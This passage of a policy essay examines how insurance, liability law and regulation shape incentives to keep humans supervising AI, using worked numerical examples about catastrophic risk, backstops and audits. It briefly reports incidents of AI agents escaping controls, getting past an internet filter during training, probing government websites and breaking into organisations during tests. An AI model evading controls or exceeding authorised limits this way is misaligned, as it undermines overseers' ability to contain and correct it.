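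A company can guard against a shared failure by checking only a sample of an agent's work. The visa company's agent files about 400 applications a day. If its clerk read only 20 of them, the checking would cost $10,000 a year instead of $200,000. If a bad update made one application in ten wrong, and she still caught 60 per cent of the mistakes in the applications she read, she would have a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 92 per cent chance by the end of the second. Without her, the company might learn of the problem only when travellers reached the border. In four weeks the agent would have filed 800 faulty applications, costing travellers $4 million.

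The company owes only $1,000 for each, so her sampling pays for itself if the company expects such an update at least once in about 75 years. If the travellers' full losses counted, sampling would pay for itself even if the company expected one only once in about 370 years. An insurer that covered the shared failure might require the sampling, but one that excluded it would save almost nothing by requiring it.

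## Who pays for a catastrophe too large to insure

If a bad update spoiled 800 visa applications, the visa company would owe $800,000, which it could probably pay. An AI developer might cause far more harm than it could pay for. Trout and colleagues report that many experts and developers fear AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. For scale, they note that Covid-19 did more than $10 trillion of direct, health-related harm in the United States alone.

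A firm would run out of money before it had paid for a loss this large. Defenders of pricing are therefore wrong to argue, for such losses, that a firm has a reason to keep someone watching its AI because it bears whatever its insurer excludes.

### The harm a developer can ignore

Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, as if the disaster would cost $100 billion. If *p* is the chance of the disaster, *H* the harm and *W* the developer's wealth, the expected loss that deters it is

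$$p \times \min(H, W)$$

and it ignores everything above that, which here is 95 per cent of the harm.

A safety programme that halved the risk would be worth $1 billion a year to society but only $50 million a year to the developer, which would turn it down if it cost $60 million a year. The developer would pay nothing for an emergency shutdown system that cut the harm from $2 trillion to $200 billion, because either amount would bankrupt it.

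Shavell also found that such firms buy too little insurance. A fair premium for full cover would be $2 billion a year, and $1.9 billion of that would protect other people. The developer would therefore refuse full cover even at that price. It would buy a smaller policy to protect its own assets, which may be why Testudo's chief executive thinks the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover.

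The example may overstate what victims could collect. Much of an AI company's value is expected future profit, and a disaster could destroy that value before anyone won a lawsuit.

Money can't compensate for some harms. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to pay. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes in which compensation would not be feasible. Governments can't fill this gap, because they too would be unable to pay damages after extinction, as Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*.

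### Where private insurance runs out

As a rule of thumb, Trout and colleagues treat a disaster that costs more than $50 billion as nearly uninsurable by ordinary private insurers, because the losses are so large and because one cause can trigger many of them at once.

As with the shared AI model, an insurer would need to hold nearly the whole sum in capital before the disaster. If investors again required an extra 5 per cent a year, $2 trillion of capital would cost $100 billion a year, equal to the developer's entire value. Capital of $50 billion would cost $2.5 billion a year.

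The disaster could also shrink the insurer's capital just when it had to pay claims. Trout and colleagues report that, after ChatGPT's release, the leading AI-related companies produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An insurer that sold no AI cover could still lose heavily on its investments if confidence in those companies collapsed.

The cover on sale to developers falls far short of the $50 billion private limit. The Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times says the biggest AI companies have the usual general liability and cyber policies, and that some insurers sell them specialist cover. It doesn't say how much cover any developer holds, but the largest AI policy it mentions, Munich Re's, pays at most $50 million, a thousandth of that limit. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Journal that the biggest companies'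 potential liabilities run into the tens of billions of dollars and perhaps the hundreds of billions. Those insurers gain from alarming figures, but even a tenth of their estimate would far exceed $50 million.

The developers can carry on without such cover because a company has to have insurance only if the law or someone whose money it needs requires it. American property companies and airlines learned this in 2001.

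### When insurers stopped covering terrorism

The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed about $42 billion of property in 2026 dollars, and the loss of life cost another $14 billion. Insurers and reinsurers had been covering terrorism for free but abandoned the market after the attacks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

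Banks required borrowers to have insurance. Trout and colleagues say the sudden loss of coverage halted major construction projects and grounded commercial aviation until the government intervened. They put the total cost of the attacks, including lost output, at about $150 billion. Most of the lost output resulted from consumers' fear, so the insurers' withdrawal explains only part of it.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and promises the insurers public money after a large attack. Under the current terms, an insurer first pays claims worth 20 per cent of its yearly premiums from the relevant policies. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $3 billion of claims would pay $760 million, and the government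 would pay $2.24 billion. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover money later through a surcharge on policies.

Congress first approved the programme for about three years and has kept renewing it. When the programme lapsed for two weeks in 2014 and 2015, some borrowers were technically in default on their loans, according to BOMA International (2026), which represents building owners and wants the programme to continue. The programme now runs to the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034. Starting in 2029, the House bill would also double the loss at which an attack can qualify, to $10 million. The Senate passed its own extension without objection on 28 September, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. Both bills would extend the programme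 by seven years, but Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, reported that they set different thresholds, so Congress still had to agree on a single version.

Both sides in the AI argument can use this history. Insurers' withdrawal halted dangerous or vulnerable projects within weeks, faster than most regulators could have acted. Trout and colleagues think that after an AI disaster, company purchasing departments could play the role banks played in 2001 by refusing to approve AI systems without adequate insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* predicts that adoption will slow even without a disaster if insurers exclude AI when policies next renew.

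But the halt lasted only until the government took over the risk. The more an industry matters to the economy, the more pressure governments face to do this. The public promise has lasted 24 years, and because it is free, insurers have little reason to charge the owner of a badly protected building the full price of the risk. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

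The programme's supporters can reply that it has cost taxpayers nothing in claims. The bill's sponsor, Mike Flood, said that nobody had ever made one, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). The programme also produces information about potential losses. According to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, the Treasury invents an attack each year, sometimes including an attack on data centres, and asks insurers how much they would lose. All but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017. A similar exercise for AI would cost little and could begin without any promise of public money.

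The comparison with AI has a serious flaw. The builders whose projects stopped in 2001 were potential victims of terrorism, and protecting them from ruin didn't make terrorists more dangerous. An AI developer creates the risk it wants someone else to cover, so a free backstop would weaken its incentive to prevent harm more than the terrorism programme weakened a builder's.

### What five remedies would do to the incentive

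The table applies five proposed remedies to the developer worth $100 billion. It assumes prices fall in line with the risk, and it leaves out loading.

| Remedy | Money available after a $2 trillion disaster | What the developer saves each year by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Mutual in which five developers each promise $10 billion | $140 billion | $50 million, plus $20 million for the other four |
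| Catastrophe bond of $10 billion | $110 billion | $55 million |
| Compulsory cover of $50 billion | $150 billion | $75 million |
| Government indemnity, with a fee equal to expected harm | $2 trillion, mostly from taxpayers | $1 billion |
| Punitive damages of $38 billion for a near miss every 20 years | $100 billion | $1 billion |

Under the first three remedies, victims receive somewhat more, but the developer still ignores more than 90 per cent of the harm. The last two could correct the developer's incentive if officials or courts can estimate the risk.

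### Mutuals and catastrophe bonds

In a mutual, the developers would insure one another. AIUC's co-founder Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests that the mutual could also enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. In the table, the mutual gives the developer no extra reason of its own to be careful, but its four rivals would each lose $10 billion in a disaster. Making the developer halve the risk would therefore save them an expected $20 million a year.

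Shipowners have similarly insured one another through mutual clubs since 1855. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, explains that a British law of 1854 had exposed them to large new claims that ordinary insurers didn't want to cover. Twelve clubs now insure more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million, buy reinsurance up to $3.1 billion, and can collect more from their members, up to about $9 billion in all. That $9 billion is a lot of cover for a shipwreck, but it would pay for less than half of 1 per cent of a $2 trillion disaster.

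Afroze proposes compulsory pools for companies that sell or use AI in finance, health care and recruitment. Members with good safety practices, including human oversight, would pay less, and a pool could suspend a careless member's cover. This would give a company some reason to keep its human reviewers. But each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim itself, share losses up to $500 million with the other pools, and rely on reinsurers above that, so the design suits the failure of a medical AI system better than a pandemic.

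A mutual insurer formed by leading AI developers would have only a few members, many of them exposed to the same mistakes. The members would also be competing to release the next model. Fear of paying for a rival's disaster might lead them to set strict rules, but they could equally agree on lenient ones that let all of them move faster. The mutual would restrain autonomy only if it could refuse to cover a member and that member couldn't operate without its cover.

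Catastrophe bonds bring in investors from outside the insurance industry. Investors put $10 billion into a trust and receive more interest than they could earn elsewhere. If the disaster happens, the money pays claims and the investors lose it. The cash is certain to be there, but tying it up is expensive. Trout and colleagues report that these bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover.

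Some scholars hope that trading in such bonds would reveal how dangerous investors think AI is. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, because a developer knows much more about its models than investors do, and someone would still have to pay for a careful assessment. The price couldn't reflect the risk of extinction, because investors who had avoided the bond would die along with those who bought it. A three-year bond would also fix the developer's cost for that period, though the developer might release many new models in the meantime. Bonds would make autonomous AI slightly easier to finance but wouldn't give anyone the power to inspect it.

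### Compulsory cover

If the law made insurance compulsory, a developer that couldn't find a policy would have to stop. The effect would depend on how much cover the law required. Nobody could sell $2 trillion of cover, so requiring that much would amount to a ban, but a developer required to have $50 million could buy a policy from Munich Re and carry on almost as before.

Trout proposes requiring developers to carry insurance with high limits that covers only catastrophes. He would not let a developer meet this requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because a disaster that ruined the developer would probably ruin the insurer too.

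In the table, compulsory cover of $50 billion raises the reward for halving the risk by only $25 million. If the insurer had to hold capital for this policy alone, that capital would cost $2.5 billion a year whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. Developers would therefore pay a high premium that fell little when they became safer, and small developers might have to leave the business. The insurer could do more to improve safety by setting conditions, such as independent tests or human approval of dangerous actions, because developers couldn't operate without the insurer's agreement.

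An insurer with that power would almost literally be issuing licences. Its approval might reassure the public about a $2 trillion risk even though it had agreed to cover only $50 billion. It would have no financial reason to stop a disaster from growing beyond that limit. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, accepts that compulsory insurance can't fully replace regulation, and expects government schemes to handle the risks that no insurer will take.

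### Government as insurer of last resort

The scheme in Trout's other 2024 paper would charge developers for the whole harm in advance. Anyone training an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for a disaster. If the developer in the example trained one model a year, its fee would be $2 billion.

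Trout designed this partly to avoid the crude pricing of the Price-Anderson Act, which charged nuclear operators for government indemnity according to their reactors' power. An operator couldn't lower that fee by running its plant more carefully. To estimate the risk from AI, Trout would survey independent experts and AI developers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If 30 per cent of experts put the annual risk at 1 in 1,000, and respondents had predicted that only 20 per cent would, everyone who gave that answer would earn a bonus. The agency could exclude a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, so the developer would gain nothing directly by understating the risk.

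The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more when many of them chose the same one. A project would receive $16 million in total if four developers gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if a single developer gave the full $4 million.

Because the government would collect the fee before any disaster, it could charge even for a risk of extinction, if officials were willing to put a number on the harm. For such a risk, the scheme would be a tax rather than insurance. Trout says the programme can also be seen as a tax on harm to others.

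The main weakness is that a mistake shared by the experts might never be discovered. The survey rewards honest answers if people expect most others to be honest, but it can't check a 1-in-1,000 estimate against events. If the experts underestimated the risk twentyfold, the fee would be $100 million, the same amount the developer expects to lose without the scheme. If they underestimated it by more, the scheme would weaken the incentive and leave taxpayers to pay. Trout accepts that both the survey method and the research funding need more testing.

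The fee would also apply to training a model, not to using it. A developer would pay the same whether its customers had a person check everything the model did or let it run a power station alone, unless the experts had accounted for this difference in advance. If priced correctly, the scheme would restrain the development of dangerous models but do little to keep a person in charge of one that already existed.

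### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would have courts make developers pay for a catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system caused a smaller harm of a kind that could have turned into a disaster, the court would add punitive damages, which are money awarded on top of the victim's compensation, usually to punish or deter.

The developer in the example ignores $1.9 billion of expected harm a year. Suppose its systems also have a near miss about once in 20 years, such as an agent that escapes its controls and does $100 million of damage before engineers stop it. If courts added $38 billion in punitive damages each time, the developer would expect to pay an average of $1.9 billion a year more, equal to the harm it now ignores. It could pay $38 billion, though it couldn't pay $2 trillion. If near misses came only once a century, the punitive damages would have to be $190 billion, which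 the developer couldn't pay either.

Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give a warning. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he accepts that developers might work to eliminate the warnings without doing much about the underlying danger. For example, a developer could fix the fault that let an agent escape but leave later agents just as likely to try escaping. Weil responds that courts should award the largest damages where preventing a smaller harm would also do the most to prevent a catastrophe.

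Few judges or juries could estimate that relationship. Trout objects that their awards would vary wildly, that the punishment might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that suitable near misses might be hard to find. He adds that developers might see lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. These are good objections to relying on the courts alone, although estimating the risk with his own survey would involve much the same difficulty.

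Punitive damages give developers no insurance cover, so they are less likely than the other remedies to license autonomy. That could change if developers insured against them. Weil himself wants to require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, according to Harvard College (2026). Trout and colleagues note that limiting punitive damages would make liability easier to insure.

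### Calls for an American backstop

The Journal reports that some industry officials want the US government to provide a liability backstop for AI, a promise to pay losses above what private insurers will bear. Trout and colleagues support one in which insurers and developers pay first. They argue that the government is already the insurer of last resort, since it can't credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help. A formal agreement would at least let it demand security measures, openness and payment in return. The government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce.

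*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-supported schemes may leave the public to cover the losses while companies keep the profits. It finds far less support among scholars for fully state-funded schemes, except where a government is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

The Trump administration has so far talked more about liability than about how to pay for a catastrophe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that the administration's support for using liability to enforce AI safety would lead to conflicts over who pays. A month later, the president's AI task force urged agencies to ease liability so that companies would disclose more (Eastland, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, 2026). David Sacks, a member of the task force, had suggested using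 insurance for nearly the opposite purpose. He said that if a company's staff had reported a safety problem internally, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to protect its executives from personal liability. That would give executives a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting it.

The effect of a government backstop on the developer would depend on whom it rescued. Suppose the government compensated victims only after the developer had lost its $100 billion. The developer would still expect to lose $100 million a year, so the promise would not make it less careful. If the government also kept the developer in business, because too many hospitals and banks relied on its models, the developer would lose that incentive to be careful. Economists call the hope of such a rescue *charity hazard*. A developer that becomes too important to close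 can benefit from it even if Congress never passes a law promising a rescue.

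## Legal rules that could favour or forbid autonomy

A government that rescues a developer reduces what the developer pays for harm without making its models safer. Courts and legislatures can likewise raise or lower what a company pays for its AI system's mistakes without changing how often the system makes them. They can also require a person to make the decision, regardless of what mistakes cost.

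### When doing without the machine is careless

In March 1928 two tugs lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. With working radio receivers, the crews would have heard the forecast and could have taken shelter, but most tug owners didn't supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He reasoned that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a cheap new safety device, so courts decide what precautions are required.

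In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau similarly argued that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, malpractice law will require hospitals to use them. At first a doctor and a machine together may do best, because they make different mistakes. As the machine improves, hospitals will come under pressure to leave diagnosis to it.

Suppose a doctor disagrees with the machine about a scan and has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Her patient is better off if she overrules it. But if courts blame doctors who wrongly overrule the machine and excuse those who follow it, she faces a 40 per cent chance of liability if she overrules it and none if she follows it. She would have a reason to follow it even if she were 90 per cent sure it was wrong. In the visa example, the clerk was worth keeping as long as she prevented more in claims than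 she cost. Under this rule, a good reviewer could prevent injuries and still add to the hospital's claims, so an insurer that priced risk accurately would charge the hospital more for having her.

Froomkin and his co-authors don't welcome this. If most medical records consisted of the machine's own diagnoses, doctors might no longer be able to check them. They want the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

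Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) is more favourable to automation. He objects that a person usually pays only for careless mistakes, while a machine's maker may be strictly liable. Suppose doctors reading 10,000 scans injure ten patients, five of them through negligence, and a machine reading the same scans would injure six. At $100,000 an injury, the doctors would owe $500,000 for the five negligent injuries, while the machine's maker, if strictly liable, would owe $600,000 for all six, so the safer option would lead to higher damages.

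Abbott would judge the machine under negligence too, once its maker shows that it is safer than a reasonable person. Later, when machines are practical substitutes for people, he would judge people by what a machine would have done. A driver who hit a child could then be negligent because a computer would have braked in time, even if no human could have.

His first step makes the comparison fairer, but by Shavell's reasoning it would also encourage overuse of the machine. Making hospitals strictly liable for their doctors' mistakes as well would avoid this problem.

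### Why the machine may still need a supervisor

The prediction that courts will require the use of AI is weakest in medicine, where American courts mostly judge doctors by what other doctors do. A hospital may therefore face little risk of liability for not using AI until its competitors have adopted it.

Hand's reasoning can also count against autonomy. If a 30-cent automated check would have prevented a $5,000 error, a company that left it out may have been careless however good its agent was. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. According to the privacy group EPIC, California's AB 316 has since January 2026 barred defendants from making a similar argument, that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A victim must still prove the rest of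 her case.

A good safety record doesn't excuse a particular mistake. A surgeon with the best record in the state is still liable if she leaves a sponge in a patient. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but if one passed a stopped school bus and hit a child, the family could point out that a careful driver would have stopped. A company may therefore still pay heavily for mistakes that people rarely make, even if its machine is safer overall.

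Courts seem more likely to require a machine with a sensible check than a machine alone. Like insurers, they would have reason to drop the check once it cost more than the harm it prevented.

### When an audit becomes a defence

California considered a more direct way to make AI cheaper to insure. The March 2025 version of the bill SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI systems as safe. Certification would have provided a defence against claims for injury and property damage. *SB 813* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, describes this protection as "near total immunity". It would also have covered companies that used a certified system, and only intentional misconduct would have removed it.

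The committee objected that a certified company would have little reason to look for new dangers, and might even avoid looking so that nobody could say it had caused harm on purpose. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Supporters answered that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency.

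The bill's author then agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that legislators later removed the presumption too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require anyone to have an audit, and it makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI.

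Suppose a company's delivery robots injure 100 pedestrians a year, at $20,000 each. Remote supervisors would cost $600,000 and prevent half the injuries, saving $1 million, so they are worth having. Courts would find the company negligent for operating without them and make it pay for every injury, but the certifier doesn't require them. The shares of victims who win their cases are invented.

| Effect of the certificate or audit | Victims who win if there are no supervisors | Damages without supervisors | Cheaper choice | Injuries a year |
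|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | $2 million | Keep supervisors | 50 |
| Immunity (March 2025) | None | $0 | Drop them | 100 |
| Presumption of care (April 2025) | 1 in 4 | $500,000 | Drop them | 100 |
| Evidence only (final law) | 9 in 10 | $1.8 million | Keep supervisors | 50 |

Under the immunity, the liability premium would fall to almost nothing while injuries doubled. But if the certifier required supervisors and checked that they were there, the company would keep them to protect a certificate worth $2 million a year. How well a certification defence prevents injuries therefore depends on what the certifier requires.

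The final law probably changes much less. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) finds the audit clause unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But companies could already cite their compliance with safety standards in court, as lawyers for injured consumers pointed out in 2025. The clause also refers to an audit that someone has performed, without saying that the company must have passed it. If an auditor warned that the robots needed supervisors and the company ignored the warning, the audit report could help the victims.

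Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest AI models. From 2028 they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay an independent auditor to check each year that they have complied. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

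Those penalties are trivial for a developer worth $100 billion. The published findings may matter more, since an insurer could refuse cover after a bad report. The plan must also deal with models the developer uses only internally, such as the one OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face attack. But the audit measures compliance with the law, so a developer could pass it by following a weak plan.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists as one kind of catastrophic risk a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A developer that kept someone in charge of the model could argue that this clause didn't apply, although the law separately covers models that escape control.

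Another Illinois bill would have helped developers more than any version of SB 813. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it had published and followed a safety protocol, published a report on the model, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill and that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

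The $100 billion developer in the earlier example expects a disaster to cost it an average of $100 million a year in damages. Under SB 3444 it could reduce that to almost nothing by publishing and following a plan, even if the plan did little to prevent the disaster.

### Strict liability for software in Europe

The European Union is moving the other way. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and replaces rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, including AI that customers use over the internet, but not free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The maker is strictly liable if a defect injures someone.

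The maker also stays responsible for what it controls after the sale, so it can be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply one that safety required. If a case is too technical for the victim to prove in full, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the victim shows this is likely. The maker can't exclude its liability by contract, which AI providers often try to do now. The new rules no longer let countries cap a maker's total liability for identical defects, as the 1985 rules did at €70 million or more. This matters if one faulty model injures people in many places.

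The Directive puts a price on only some of AI's harm, for two reasons. It covers injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. The woman who cancelled her holiday and the traveller at the border would get nothing. A victim must also show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A scanner that misses one tumour in 10,000 may not be defective just because it missed the victim's. A low average error rate could therefore help the maker, though a court might still expect the scanner to catch an obvious tumour.

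The maker usually pays under these rules, but the hospital decides whether a doctor checks the result. A maker worried about claims could charge hospitals more if they use the machine without a doctor's check, or state in the instructions that a doctor must confirm every diagnosis. Courts consider both the instructions and the foreseeable use of a product when deciding what safety people may expect, so an instruction that every hospital ignores may not protect the maker.

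### Decisions that require a person

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that, from July 2027, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, and can't use a result that this person finds inaccurate or misleading. The employer needs this reviewer even if the system makes fewer unfair decisions than managers do or qualifies for a lower insurance premium without one.

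The law is weaker than the word "ban" might suggest. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), the civil penalty is $500 a violation. If corroborating a dismissal takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, skipping it saves $120. An employer that cared only about the penalty would skip it unless the chance of having to pay was at least 24 per cent. But public prosecutors can also ask courts for punitive damages and for orders to stop the violations. And once someone shows that an employer used an automated decision system, the employer must prove that it complied or didn't primarily rely on the system.

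A reviewer who approves everything may technically comply with the law. She can also corroborate the result with the same data the system used, and so could miss any error in that data. The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers and workers will probably argue in court about what the word means.

Since 2018, EU data protection law has had a similar rule, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with serious effects based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that an automatically calculated credit score could itself be such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A decision may therefore still count as automated when a person signs it off, if that person almost always follows the machine's output.

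PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. This is close to what Froomkin and his co-authors wanted, and it would stop a malpractice insurer from pushing doctors out of these decisions. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* adds that lawyers in the state may not leave core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI.

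### Why developers paused in 2026

The largest AI companies also restrained themselves several times in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

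OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

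The companies attributed the pauses to safety or security findings, and nobody seems to have reported that a premium or an insurer's demand prompted any of them. Either would be a surprising cause, because the largest AI policy on the market pays only $50 million. Fear of lawsuits, new laws or lost customers may have contributed, since a scandal can harm a developer in ways no insurer can cover.

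The findings led to pauses within days or weeks, much sooner than a claims record could have raised a premium. But the companies decided for themselves when to resume. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, to avoid falling behind competitors. The pauses mostly affected the developers' training, testing and releases, so they gave a business already using an agent, such as the travel company, no reason to supervise it more closely.

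### Conditions that push each way

| What matters | Pushes towards autonomy | Pushes against autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of human review | Exceeds the claims it prevents | Is less than the claims it prevents |
| Duty of care | Courts blame people who overrule a better machine | Courts blame companies that leave a machine unchecked |
| Liability for people and machines | Both pay only for carelessness | Only the machine's maker is strictly liable |
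| Audits and certificates | They block lawsuits without requiring supervision | They require supervision, or serve only as evidence |
| Victims' losses | The law or a contract leaves them uncompensated | The company must pay for them in full |
| Premium | Stays the same however much the company uses its agent | Rises with use and falls with supervision |
| Company's finances | It can't pay, or expects a rescue | It has assets to lose, or can't operate without insurance |
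| After a disaster | Government takes over the risk cheaply | Insurers withdraw and customers insist on cover |
| Direct rules | None apply, or a reviewer can approve everything | A person must genuinely make or check the decision |
| Developers' safety findings | Competitors' progress outweighs them | They lead to a pause or a cancelled release |
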